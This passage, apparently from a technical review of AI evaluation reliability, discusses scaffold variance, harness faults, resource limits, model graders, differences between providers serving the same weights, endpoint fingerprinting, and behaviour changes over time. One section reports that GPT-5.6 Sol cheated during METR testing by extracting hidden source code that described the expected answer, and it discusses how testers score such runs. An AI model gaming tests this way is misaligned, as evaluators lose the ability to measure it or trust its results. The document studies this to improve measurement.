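Changing the scaffold moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, whereas changing the model under one scaffold moved the score by 2.5 to 5 points. Zhang and colleagues calculate that the average variance between scaffolds was 7.8 times that between models.

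The scaffold effect is convincing, because all three models improved at every step and the average rose from 53.2 to 63.2 per cent. The ratio of 7.8 is much less certain, and Zhang and colleagues do not claim it is universal. They picked models close together on a coding leaderboard and scaffolds ranging from minimal to full, and both choices raise the ratio. Rerun noise could also account for most of the variance between models. If half the variation in outcomes comes from reruns (a κ of 0.5), three identical models would show an average variance of about 4 in this design, more than the 2.37 observed.

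Zhang and colleagues compared each pair of models across each pair of scaffolds and found that the order reversed in six of nine cases, the maximum possible with three scaffolds. These reversals are weak evidence because noise alone would produce 4.5 on average if the three models were equally good.

In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) reanalysed a larger dataset of 29,923 runs from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which covers nine capability benchmarks. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues at Princeton University introduced HAL in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025). Across all nine benchmarks together, there was about an even chance that models contributed more variance than scaffolds.

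Hardy and colleagues then calculated generalisability coefficients for two kinds of ranking. When they ranked combinations of model and scaffold, the coefficient was between 0.935 and 0.994, depending on the benchmark. When they ranked the models themselves, treating the scaffold as a source of error, it was between 0.148 and 0.841. A leaderboard can therefore help a buyer choose a complete agent even if it doesn't reliably show which model is best.

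More tasks would hardly help. With unlimited tasks, the coefficient for ranking models approaches

σ_M² / (σ_M² + σ_MA² / n)

where σ_M² is the variance between models, σ_MA² is the variance from models suiting some scaffolds better than others, and n is the number of scaffolds. If the two variances are equal, one scaffold gives at most 0.5 however many tasks it runs, while four scaffolds give up to 0.8. On Online Mind2Web, a benchmark of website tasks, unlimited tasks would raise the coefficient only from 0.148 to 0.153.

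Hardy and colleagues also estimated how closely the rankings of the same models on the same tasks agree between two scaffolds, where 1 means full agreement. The estimates range from 0.151 for Online Mind2Web to 0.852 for CORE-Bench Hard, which asks agents to reproduce published research. The estimates are imprecise because six of the nine benchmarks had only two scaffolds. The 95 per cent interval for Online Mind2Web runs from 0.004 to 0.577.

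Their most relevant finding for stability is an estimated 84 per cent probability that success on individual tasks varies more with the scaffold than with the model. An operator who switches a model's scaffold may therefore see no change in its average score, even though some tasks that used to work now fail.

### One locked scaffold or full disclosure

If every model uses the same scaffold, differences in retries or tools can't explain a difference in scores. For this reason, Pinchuk's *TML-bench* (2026) ran ten open models through one agent program, Kilo Code, on four data-science competitions. Such comparisons used to be rare. Kapoor and colleagues found that four or more of their models had been tested with the same scaffold on only two of their nine benchmarks. Customising the scaffold for each model risks tuning it to the benchmark, according to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*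 (2025). Epoch AI found that switching scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 per cent and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15 per cent.

The main objection to a common scaffold is that it may suit some models better than others. HAL provides evidence for this because it standardises the evaluation harness but lets testers use different scaffolds. On Online Mind2Web, Claude models did better with the BrowserUse scaffold and OpenAI models did better with SeeAct, so requiring either one would have favoured one vendor. A neutral scaffold can also lower performance. Kapoor and colleagues compared their general-purpose scaffold with a task-specific one on two benchmarks, and the task-specific one did better in 20 of 24 comparisons.

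OpenAI made the same objection to ARC-AGI-3 two months before Astra's launch. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action and deleted the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. The model therefore had to work out each game again at every move. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model used a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra are consistent with this finding.

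According to ARC Prize, the Standard harness compares models under the same minimal conditions, while the Provider Adapter harness measures how well a model performs with the features its vendor designed for it. ARC Prize now publishes both scores with labels.

Zhang and colleagues accept two designs, one that locks the scaffold and one that tests every model with every scaffold, using at least two of each. In both cases they want testers to publish a "Harness Card" that describes seven layers: execution, tools, context, scheduling, observability (what the scaffold logs), verification, and governance (such as permissions and human approval). They argue that readers comparing two scores could then at least tell from the cards whether the scaffolds differed.

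Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that disclosure does not stop a vendor from trying many scaffolds and publishing the best. In a hypothetical example, ten scaffolds are equally good on average for a model, but their scores on this benchmark vary with a standard deviation of 3 points. The best of the ten would score about 4.6 points above the average, and a complete card for that scaffold would omit the other nine. A locked scaffold prevents this if the vendor did not choose it.

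A locked scaffold also needs a version number. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* notes a significant upgrade to its scaffold in February 2026, so scores from before and after the upgrade may differ even for the same model.

Locking the scaffold doesn't make agents stable either. Pinchuk's study ran each model five times under each of three time limits. On one competition with 20 minutes per run, GLM 4.7 Flash had a median prediction error of 0.108, but the middle half of its runs ranged from 0.070 to 0.222. These figures cover only successful runs, so the success rate has to appear beside them. The study can't isolate the effect of time, because each limit came with its own instructions.

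### Faults in evaluation harnesses

Software that tests models can itself have faults. In *Towards Evaluation Engineering*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 57 evaluation harnesses on GitHub. They collected 19,638 issue reports and classified 16,560 of them using language models calibrated against human labels.

The most common root causes were missing features (24.3 per cent), gaps in the documentation (20.3 per cent) and missing checks on inputs (17.2 per cent). Scoring errors made up 8.3 per cent. The largest share of issues, 41.4 per cent, arose where a harness loads models, datasets and graders. Nearly half of the issues with preparing a model involved remote services, for example failed logins, changed endpoints and rate limits. Only 13 of the 57 harnesses quantify the uncertainty of a score, and only 5 warn users when a score has fallen since the last run.

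These percentages describe what users report, including feature requests and questions, and don't measure the effect on scores. Users easily notice a crash, but they may never report a grader that marks 2 per cent of correct answers wrong. Scoring errors could therefore matter more than their 8.3 per cent share of reports suggests.

HAL's logs show how such faults affect scores. One scaffold for τ-bench's airline tasks contained real test examples in its instructions, which Kapoor and colleagues discovered only after paying for the runs. On another benchmark, the task required a blank answer if agents found nothing, while the scaffold required an answer marked as incomplete. Some models then submitted their explanation as the answer. On three benchmarks, agents met an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file in about 40 per cent of failed tasks.

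### Memory and time limits

Even with the same model, scaffold and tasks, the computer can change the result. In *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), Anthropic ran one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings, from the benchmark's exact specification for each task to no limit. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher without limits.

Two effects produced this gain. At the exact specification, the system killed an agent's environment if it exceeded its memory allowance even briefly, and 5.8 per cent of tasks failed from infrastructure errors. With three times the specified resources, errors fell to 2.1 per cent, but the success rate changed no more than noise would explain, because most of the interrupted runs would have failed anyway. With still more resources, errors fell by another 1.6 percentage points and success rose by almost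 4. The extra resources let agents use approaches that had been impossible before, such as installing large software packages.

The size of the effect depends on the tasks. On SWE-bench, increasing memory fivefold raised scores by only 1.54 points across 227 problems with ten runs each. Anthropic advises being sceptical of gaps below 3 points on agent leaderboards unless the configurations are public and match. Its engineers noticed that success rates varied with the time of day, but they have not measured this.

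Resource limits could distort stability scores more than average scores. A task whose peak memory use is close to the limit may crash in one run and finish in the next, even when the model takes the same steps. Anthropic recommends giving each task a guaranteed amount of resources and a higher cut-off, set so that scores at the two levels differ only by noise.

Terminal-Bench adopted this method for version 4.0 and gave every task an eight-hour limit. Frontier models now rarely run out of time, but Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes did. It used 21.6 billion tokens in its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5, so the same time limit constrains one model more than another.

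### How testers count cheating runs

When an agent finds the answer key instead of solving the task, the tester has to decide how to score the run. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, faced this problem when testing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's measure of capability is the 50 per cent time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

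| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* equates 270 hours to nearly seven working weeks. Leaving out the cheating runs removed all the data for several long tasks, which are the most informative for a capable model. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It also believes that the scaffold's prompts and a task's exact wording can affect how often a model cheats.

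How testers count cheating also changes a stability score. Suppose an agent runs a task five times, solves it honestly twice, cheats twice and fails once. If cheating counts as failure, 4 of the 10 pairs of runs agree. If it counts as success, 6 of 10 agree, and if the tester drops the runs with cheating, 1 of the 3 remaining pairs agrees. Recording cheating as a separate outcome would let readers apply any of these rules.

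Preventing cheating also affects models unequally. Cursor, which sells a coding agent, reran a multi-language version of SWE-bench after blocking access to published solutions. The score differed from the normal one by under 1 point for Claude Opus 4.6 but by 9.1 points for Claude Opus 4.8 at its "Max" setting. Cursor has a stake in the result because it promotes its own benchmark, which avoids this problem.

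### Models as graders

A model used as a grader adds its own random variation. If a model gives the same answer in every run but the grader misjudges it at random 4 per cent of the time, two runs will get the same grade only 92 per cent of the time. Grading each transcript twice shows how much of the apparent instability comes from the grader.

Other grader errors are systematic. A grader with order bias tends to choose whichever of two answers comes first, so the tester should show each pair in both orders and treat contradictory verdicts as a tie. A grader may also favour answers from its own vendor's models, perhaps because their style is familiar. In an invented example, a grader scores one model from its own vendor and one from another vendor, and 60 per cent of each model's answers are acceptable. The grader passes 95 per cent of the acceptable answers from both models, but it also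 passes 20 per cent of the unacceptable answers from its own vendor's model and 10 per cent of those from the other. Its own vendor's model therefore scores 65 per cent and the other 61 per cent, although the two are equally good.

Using AILuminate, Messing found that the choice of grader can add far more uncertainty to an average score than the wording of the prompt. Averaging scores from several graders reduces errors that differ between them but can't remove a bias they share, such as a preference for long answers.

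A fixed snapshot of the grader prevents a vendor's update from changing scores halfway through a study. But the snapshot keeps the grader's existing errors, and a long-running benchmark will eventually need a new version. Testers can tell from Terminal-Bench's version numbers how much they need to redo. If the first number changes, they must rerun the agents. If the second changes, for instance after a model grader is adjusted, they only need to grade the stored results again. If only the third changes, old scores remain valid.

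Anchor items, which are answers that people have already judged, can show whether a grader is accurate as well as consistent. Every new grader must score them. Suppose people accepted 120 of 200 anchor answers. If the old grader also passes 120 and its replacement passes 132, a 6-point rise in a model's score after the switch may come entirely from the grader. The anchors should include answers from every vendor, because otherwise a grader that favours models from its own family could pass the check.

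The people who score the anchors also need calibration. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR recruited four maintainers of three open-source projects to review patches that agents had written for SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers would have rejected many patches that passed the automatic tests. They also reviewed the original human-written patches. If they accepted only 80 per cent of those, for example, a tester should compare an agent's acceptance rate with 80 per cent rather than 100.

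## Comparisons of the same model at different providers

When a company publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough hardware can run the model and sell access to it. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) counted 29 providers on AI Ping, a service that monitors providers and routes requests to them, and found that 23 offered the open model DeepSeek-V3.1. The researchers, who work for the company behind AI Ping, argue that customers can't tell from a model's name what they will get, because providers differ in speed, context length, supported request formats and error handling. A stability score from one provider therefore describes that endpoint on that date, and the same weights may score differently at another provider.

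### Why the same weights behave differently

Some providers reduce the numerical precision of the weights to save money. If each weight is a 16-bit number, a model with 70 billion weights needs 140 gigabytes of memory. Rounding the weights to 8 bits, a form of quantisation, halves that. It also shifts the model's probabilities slightly, which can change the answer when two tokens are nearly tied. Quantisation affects every request in the same way, unlike rounding differences caused by server load, which vary from request to request. A quantised model can therefore give different answers from the original while being just as consistent across repeated requests.

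Providers also need a chat template, which turns a conversation into the single string of text that the model reads, with markers for the start and end of each turn. The model learned one exact layout in training, so even a small deviation gives it unfamiliar input. When the model calls a tool, it writes the call as text, and the provider's parser must extract the tool's name and arguments. If the parser can't read a valid call, it appears to the customer that the model failed to use the tool. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares models and providers, found that some endpoints for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b scored 22 per cent on a tool-calling benchmark, compared with 37 per cent for Artificial Analysis's own copy of the weights.

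Other differences come from settings that never take effect. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) describes a test of gpt-oss-120b on competition mathematics at high reasoning effort. Six providers scored 93.3 per cent, but Microsoft Azure scored 80 per cent. A Microsoft employee explained that Azure's old version of vLLM, a program for serving models, ignored the effort setting and used medium effort for every request. After Microsoft fixed this, Azure also scored 93.3 per cent. Epoch AI found a similar fault when it used Amazon Bedrock through OpenRouter. The effort setting didn't arrive correctly, so gpt-oss performed the same at all three effort levels.

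Limits on answer length can have an even larger effect, because a reasoning model that runs out of tokens may never reach an answer. Epoch AI found that gpt-oss-120b needs more than 32,000 tokens to answer the science questions in GPQA-Diamond properly, and some providers allow fewer. Others cut answers off before the limit they advertise. In Artificial Analysis' tests of GLM-5.2, the endpoints with the tightest limits scored no more than half the reference score on difficult science questions. All these scores measure capability, but the same faults would change a stability score.

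Caches and hardware also affect results. A server stores intermediate results for earlier tokens to avoid recalculating them, and a fault in this cache may affect only long answers. Epoch AI found that even the way a provider splits a model across several GPUs has a small, measurable effect. It also found that providers served the newer GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the established Qwen3, and that they usually fix such bugs over time. A comparison made soon after a release may therefore be a poor guide to how the same providers perform a few months later.

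### How Stability Monitor compares endpoints

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) presents Stability Monitor, a system that detects these differences from an endpoint's answers alone. Three of the paper's four authors work for Project VAIL, the company that runs the monitor, so they have an interest in showing that customers need it.

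The monitor sends a fixed set of prompts to an endpoint and samples several answers to each. This takes 800 requests in total, each involving only a few tokens. The monitor converts every answer into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the text. The vectors for all the prompts together form the endpoint's fingerprint.

To compare two fingerprints, the monitor calculates the energy distance for each prompt and adds up the results:

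D(X, Y) = 2E‖X − Y‖ − E‖X − X′‖ − E‖Y − Y′‖

X and X′ are two answers from the first fingerprint, and Y and Y′ are two answers from the second. ‖X − Y‖ is the distance between two vectors, and E is the average over all such pairs. The formula subtracts the spread within each fingerprint from the distance between them. If both endpoints draw their answers from the same distribution, the terms cancel and D is zero.

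Suppose the only possible answers are "yes" and "no", and their vectors are a distance of 1 apart. Endpoint A answers "yes" 90 per cent of the time and endpoint B 60 per cent. An answer from A differs from an answer from B 42 per cent of the time, two answers from A differ 18 per cent of the time, and two from B differ 48 per cent of the time. D is therefore 2 × 0.42 − 0.18 − 0.48 = 0.18. If both endpoints answered "yes" half the time, D would be 0, even though two answers from the same endpoint would differ half the time. Leshin and colleagues call their subject "endpoint stability", but their monitor measures stability over time and differences between providers, not repeat-run stability.

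Two fingerprints of an unchanged endpoint will differ slightly by chance, so the monitor runs a permutation test. It pools each prompt's answers from both fingerprints, then many times over splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes and recalculates the total distance. The p-value is the share of random splits that produce a distance at least as large as the real one.

The monitor takes a new fingerprint every few hours and compares it with a baseline. With six comparisons a day and a significance level of 5 per cent, an unchanged endpoint would trigger a false alarm about every three days. To avoid this, the monitor combines the p-values using e-values, a measure of evidence that stays valid however often the tester looks at the data. It declares a change event only when the accumulated evidence passes a fixed threshold, and the latest fingerprint then becomes the baseline.

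Leshin and colleagues checked the method on models they hosted themselves. They took a fingerprint every hour and made one change at a time:

| Change | Example | Fingerprints until detection |
|---|---|---|
| Model family | Qwen to Llama | 1 |
| Model version | Qwen2.5-0.5B to Qwen3-0.6B | 1 |
| Serving software | vLLM to Transformers | 1 |
| Quantisation | Qwen2.5-14B, 16-bit to 8-bit | 1 |
| Temperature | 0.7 to 0.6 | 18 |

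The temperature change took 18 hours to detect, and at one fingerprint every four hours it would have taken three days. A provider could make a change of that size and reverse it the next day without triggering an alert. The monitor recorded no false alarms in these tests, which used a local endpoint, but false alarms are more likely on a commercial service, where the load fluctuates.

### Findings for Kimi K2

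Leshin and colleagues then monitored Kimi K2, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, at several providers. In November 2025, nearly every fingerprint from the provider DeepInfra triggered a change event, whereas Moonshot's own service showed no changes. DeepInfra may have spread requests across machines with different hardware or software, so that each fingerprint captured a different mix of machines. It probably wasn't replacing the model every few hours. The researchers acknowledge that such constant variation is hard to distinguish from a series of separate changes.

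A change that the monitor flagged at the provider Parasail in December is easier to interpret, because Parasail confirmed that it had switched to another hardware supplier after a machine failed. The fingerprint showed only that the answers had changed, not whether they had improved or worsened.

The researchers also compared selected providers with each other over two days in November. Each provider's fingerprints were closer to one another than to any other provider's, so a tester could use a fingerprint to identify which of these companies was serving the model.

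### Moonshot's checks for providers

Moonshot had its own reasons to investigate, because users were reporting poor results from other companies' copies of its models. It released a test called K2 Vendor Verifier, which EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* describes in detail. The test sends a provider the same requests that Moonshot sent to its own service and checks whether the model decides to call a tool in the same cases. The result is an F1 score:

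F1 = 2 × both / (2 × both + provider only + official only)

"Both" is the number of requests in which the provider's model and the official one each called a tool. The other two terms count requests in which only one did. A score of about 0.73 or more is a rough pass. A separate measure, schema accuracy, is the share of tool calls whose arguments have the required format.

An F1 score is hard to interpret without knowing how consistent the official service is from one run to the next. Suppose that, out of 4,000 requests, the official model always calls a tool on 800, calls one half the time on another 800, and never calls one on the rest. Two runs of the official service would each make about 1,200 calls, but only about 1,000 of them would fall on the same requests, so a perfect copy would score about 0.83. An endpoint that made 1,200 calls at random would still score about 0.30, so the useful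 part of the scale runs from 0.30 to 0.83.

In April 2026, Moonshot released a broader test, the Kimi Vendor Verifier, alongside its model Kimi K2.6. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* lists six checks:

| Check | What it examines |
|---|---|
| Pre-verification | Whether the endpoint enforces the limits on temperature and other settings |
| OCRBench | Basic image handling, in a five-minute test |
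| MMMU Pro | Processing of varied images |
| AIME 2025 | Long answers, which reveal cache faults and damage from quantisation |
| K2VV ToolCall | Tool-call F1 and schema accuracy |
| SWE-bench | Complete programming tasks by an agent |

An endpoint must pass the first check before taking the others. The full series takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each, so a provider could run it before a launch or major update but not every few hours. Most of the checks are capability benchmarks, on which a provider could match Moonshot's average while getting different questions right. Only the tool-call check compares behaviour request by request.

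Moonshot found that many of the poor results came from incorrect decoding settings. Its own service now enforces a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 in thinking mode. This prevents accidental differences in settings, but nobody can test the official service in this mode at temperature 0. A fair comparison has to use a temperature of 1.0 at every provider and take enough samples to average out the extra variation.

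Moonshot's official service scored 91.0 on OCRBench, 98.4 on AIME 2025 and 78.8 on MMMU Pro. Moonshot publishes these figures for providers to match and has promised a public leaderboard of their results. It also competes with those providers, and its newsletter on the earlier test, *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025), says the official service delivers "a major performance boost" in tool calling.

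### A failure traced to the chat template

A developer used the earlier verifier to find out why Kimi K2 performed badly on vLLM. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* reports that Moonshot's service produced 1,286 valid tool calls in 4,000 requests, while the published model on vLLM 0.11.0 produced 218.

Most of the failures occurred because the prompt lacked the marker that opens the assistant's turn. The chat template adds this marker only if the serving software switches on an option. For security reasons, vLLM passes on only the options that a template function names explicitly, and Kimi's function accepted this one through a catch-all, so vLLM dropped it. Without the marker, the model continued the conversation as plain text instead of giving a structured reply. The developer found the fault by building the prompt separately and sending it to a lower-level interface, where most of the failures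 disappeared.

Two smaller faults remained. vLLM converted empty messages into a list, and the template then inserted the code for that list into the prompt. The parser also expected tool calls to have labels such as "functions.search:2". When the model wrote "search:2", the parser crashed and discarded the call. The model had copied the short form from earlier turns written by other systems. Moonshot's service prevents this by rewriting old labels before the model sees them.

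After Moonshot corrected the template, the F1 score reached 0.84, with 1,007 valid calls according to the article's table and 971 according to its text. Schema accuracy was still only 76 per cent, partly because the model sometimes called tools that appeared earlier in the conversation but weren't available for the current request. Moonshot's service prevents this with the Enforcer, a component that blocks any token that would name an unavailable tool, but vLLM had no equivalent at the time.

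### Gateways that resell access

Gateways such as OpenRouter also resell access to closed models. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ten anonymised commercial gateways delivered the models customers requested.

They wrote 55 questions on mathematics, science, recent events and geography, and required every answer to list its reasoning steps in a fixed format. From each answer they extracted features such as correctness, the number and length of the steps, and the use of mathematical notation. They collected answers from 24 models through the vendors' own services and trained a classifier to recognise each model. They waited at least two hours before repeating a question, to limit the effect of caches. This precaution is useful in any repeat-run test, because a service that returned a stored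 answer to identical requests would look perfectly stable.

The researchers then put each question to each gateway five times. The table gives the share of answers that the classifier attributed to the named model:

| Named model | Vendor's own service | Gateways, lowest to highest | Number of gateways |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.2% | 46.9–95.3% | 10 |
| GPT-5 | 97.1% | 13.1–97.1% | 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.0% | 54.9–96.0% | 6 |
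| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.1% | 58.2–97.1% | 6 |

In 20 of the 31 combinations of gateway and model, the share was below 90 per cent, and in four it was below half. Lin and colleagues suggest that some gateways may be sending requests to a different model. This is a plausible explanation for a share of 13 per cent, but the classifier's results don't prove it. A gateway that added its own instructions or shortened answers would also change the features, even if it used the right model. In either case, a stability score obtained through the gateway would be misleading.

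In a second test, the user stated a preference early in a 25-turn conversation and later changed it. GPT-4o passed the final memory check in all five runs on OpenAI's service but in only two on one gateway. A gateway can also do better than OpenAI's service. GPT-4o mini passed the check at turn 24 in four of five runs on another gateway but in only one of five on OpenAI's service.

### Whether the vendor's service is the right reference

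Moonshot and Lin and colleagues both treat the vendor's own service as the standard. This makes sense for a customer who wants to know what would change if they moved to a cheaper provider. It is less suited to checking whether a provider runs the published weights correctly, because the vendor's service may include more than the weights. A provider that ran Kimi K2 exactly as published, without the Enforcer or the rewriting of labels, would lose points for lacking components that Moonshot hadn't released with the model. Epoch AI also objects that vendors' services often offer weaker data-security guarantees than other providers do, so testers may not want to send them private questions.

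The alternative is to run the weights independently. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models with Meta's released weights and found that 11 gave a different distribution of answers. Some of these were further from Meta's weights than a different model would have been. The test statistic was closely related to energy distance, and each audit cost less than a dollar. In simulations with about ten answers per prompt, the test had a median 77 per cent chance of detecting a change such as quantisation or watermarking, but it was much weaker at detecting a reduction from 32-bit to 16-bit precision. An endpoint that passes may therefore still differ slightly from the weights.

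Artificial Analysis also hosts the official weights itself as a reference and publishes the commands it uses. It counts an endpoint as equal to the reference if the endpoint's accuracy falls within the reference's 95 per cent confidence interval. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, most endpoints met this criterion and DeepSeek's own service scored slightly above the self-hosted model, so using either as the reference would have led to similar conclusions.

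However, a self-hosted copy can also have faults. The reference in Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.0 Methodology* typically runs on vLLM. A tester who used vLLM 0.11.0 as the reference for Kimi K2 would have treated its 218 valid tool calls as correct and the 1,286 from Moonshot's service as a deviation. Testers should therefore compare their copy with the vendor's service and explain any large gap before they judge other providers.

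Project VAIL also compares each provider with the pooled answers of all the others, which requires no official reference. This identifies outliers but can't show which providers are correct. If four out of five providers used the faulty template, the fifth would look faulty.

### Closed models

Testers can't host their own copy of a closed model such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, but they can compare the routes through which it is available. Claude Opus 5.5 has five, so a tester could fingerprint each on the same day and calculate the energy distance between every pair. If one differs from the other four, it needs investigating. If all five match, customers can expect similar behaviour from each, although all five could still differ from the version that Anthropic evaluated before release.

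Gao and colleagues suggest using an endpoint's own earlier answers as the reference. This can reveal a change, but it can't show whether the endpoint was serving the right model to begin with.

Vendors could close this gap by publishing a baseline for each snapshot, consisting of a set of prompts, the exact settings and many sampled answers to each prompt from a copy that the vendor controls. Customers could then use a permutation test to compare any provider's answers with the baseline. Moonshot already supplies something similar for tool calls, but it records only one decision per request, which doesn't show how much the model varies by itself. A provider could recognise the public prompts and treat them differently from ordinary requests. An independent tester with access to the vendor's controlled copy could guard against this by keeping a second set of prompts private.

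## Observation of models over time

When an endpoint's answers differ between March and September, the vendor may have changed the model or had a server fault. The test items or the people judging the answers may also have changed.

### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

For *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou sent the same prompts to the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, OpenAI's main models at the time. The *Harvard Data Science Review* published a journal version in 2024. In the study's best-known task, the models had to say whether a number such as 17077 is prime. The July 2023 version of the paper reported that GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6 per cent in March to 2.4 per cent in June, and many readers concluded that the model had got worse.

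| Capability test of GPT-4 | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Prime or composite: 500 primes | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| Prime or composite: 500 primes, 500 composites | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Code that passes its tests exactly as returned | 52% | 10% |
| Code that passes after removal of extra text | 52% | 70% |

Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, pointed out that all 500 numbers in the primality test were prime. They also tested 500 composite numbers and found that the March snapshot almost always answered "prime" and the June snapshot almost always answered "composite", regardless of the number. Because the original test contained only primes, this change in the usual answer looked like a large loss of ability.

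A later version of the study added 500 composites, and accuracy still fell from 84.0 to 51.1 per cent. The June snapshot labelled 98.7 per cent of the numbers composite, so its accuracy was close to chance. The March snapshot did much better than Narayanan and Kapoor's results would suggest, probably because the two sets of composites differ. Narayanan and Kapoor excluded numbers with a factor below 30, whereas the later version drew composites at random. About 95 per cent of the composites in its range have a factor below 30, and more than half are even. A test with two possible answers therefore needs equal numbers of each, items of varied difficulty and a separate error rate for each answer.

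The coding score fell because the format of the replies changed. The prompt asked for code only, but the June snapshot put formatting marks around the code, so the automatic judge rejected it. Without the marks, the June code was better than the March code. Both results matter, because the format change would have broken customer software that ran the replies directly. A time series should keep the raw replies and score format separately from content.

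Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that GPT-4's behaviour had changed but that the study gave no evidence of lost capability. Zou, who co-wrote the study, said in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very difficult to tell whether the models were getting better or worse in general. Stability over time depends on how much behaviour changes, which the study's opinion survey measures best. GPT-3.5 answered almost all of the 1,506 questions in both March and June, but 27 per cent of its answers changed. When Chen, Zaharia and Zou ran each snapshot twice, 2.8 per cent of answers differed between the March runs and 7.0 per cent between the June runs. Most of the 27 per cent therefore came from the change of version.

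An average score can hide changes in individual answers. On questions from a US medical exam, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by only 0.8 percentage points between two snapshots of the model, but 27.9 per cent of its answers changed.

### When the judges change

In July 2023, Willison (2023) doubted that GPT-4 was declining and thought it more likely that users were noticing its flaws as the novelty wore off. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) used votes from the public website Chatbot Arena to test whether people had become harder to satisfy. Visitors to the site write a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models, and pick the better one, declare a tie or mark both as bad.

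The analysis covered 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models with fixed versions (dated snapshots or published weights). The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1 per cent, and for the same pair of models it rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The share rose for all 14 pairs that had many votes in both years, from 15.5 to 23.3 per cent overall.

Several comparisons suggest that the judges changed rather than the models:

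- Among voters active for at least a month, the share rose by 1.90 points a month, so newcomers alone can't explain the increase. The study identifies voters by network address, which may cover more than one person.
- People who joined later were harsher from their first vote.
- The increase was 1.63 points a month after adjustment for the language, subject and difficulty of prompts, and 1.30 points on easy English prompts.
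- In 2024, voters who picked a winner chose the stronger model as often at the end as at the start. If one model had declined, its rivals would have beaten it more often.

These checks are convincing for individual models but can't fully rule out a cause that affects all models at once. The prompts may have become harder in ways the difficulty labels don't capture, and we can't check this because the data don't include the prompt texts. Even so, a tester who asks people whether answers are acceptable could record a decline of about 20 points a year in a model that has not changed.

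### Fixed models whose answers changed length

Chen, Zheng and Zhu also checked whether the supposedly fixed models had behaved the same throughout, using answer length as an indicator. They calculated a monthly trend for 40 models, adjusting for the opposing model, the length of the prompt and whether it was in English. They classed a model as stable if its trend was below 0.5 per cent a month, or below 1 per cent and not statistically significant. Only 8 models met this criterion.

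For 8 of the other 32, the trend is less than twice its standard error and could be noise. The remaining 24 include many open-weight models. Answers from Meta's Llama 3 70B, for example, grew by 5.9 per cent a month for almost four months, or about a quarter in total.

Meta published those weights as a fixed file, so they are unlikely to have changed. The researchers suggest that a different system prompt (the standing instructions sent with each request), decoding setting or length limit could have had this effect. A corrected chat template or a move to another provider could also have caused it. Visitors may also have started asking for longer texts, but a general change in requests would not easily explain why Claude 3 Opus's answers became 3.2 per cent shorter each month over much of the same period. A log of the serving settings would have narrowed down the possible causes.

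For pairs of models that passed the length check, "both are bad" votes rose by 1.16 points a month, compared with 1.71 overall. Harsher judging therefore remains the best explanation for most of the trend, though changes in how the models were served may have contributed to the overall rise.

### Anthropic's faults in August and September 2025

Vendors can investigate causes that outsiders have to infer. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults in the systems that serve Claude:

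| Fault | Effect |
|---|---|
| Routing error, from August 5 | Some Claude Sonnet 4 requests went to servers configured for a longer context window |
| Wrong setting on some servers, from August 25 | Unlikely tokens became probable, so Thai or Chinese characters could appear in English answers |
| Compiler fault, triggered in late August | The software sometimes dropped the most probable token |

Anthropic gives shares of affected requests only for the routing error. The error affected 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests at first, but after a routine load-balancing change on August 29, the share rose to 16 per cent in the worst hour. About 30 per cent of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message sent to the wrong servers. Later messages from the same user often went to the same servers, so the error affected some people far more than others. On Amazon Bedrock, the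 share never exceeded 0.18 per cent.

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic's evaluations didn't detect the problem. Anthropic says this was partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and admits it relied too much on noisy evaluations. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to users' conversations, and the symptoms varied between platforms.

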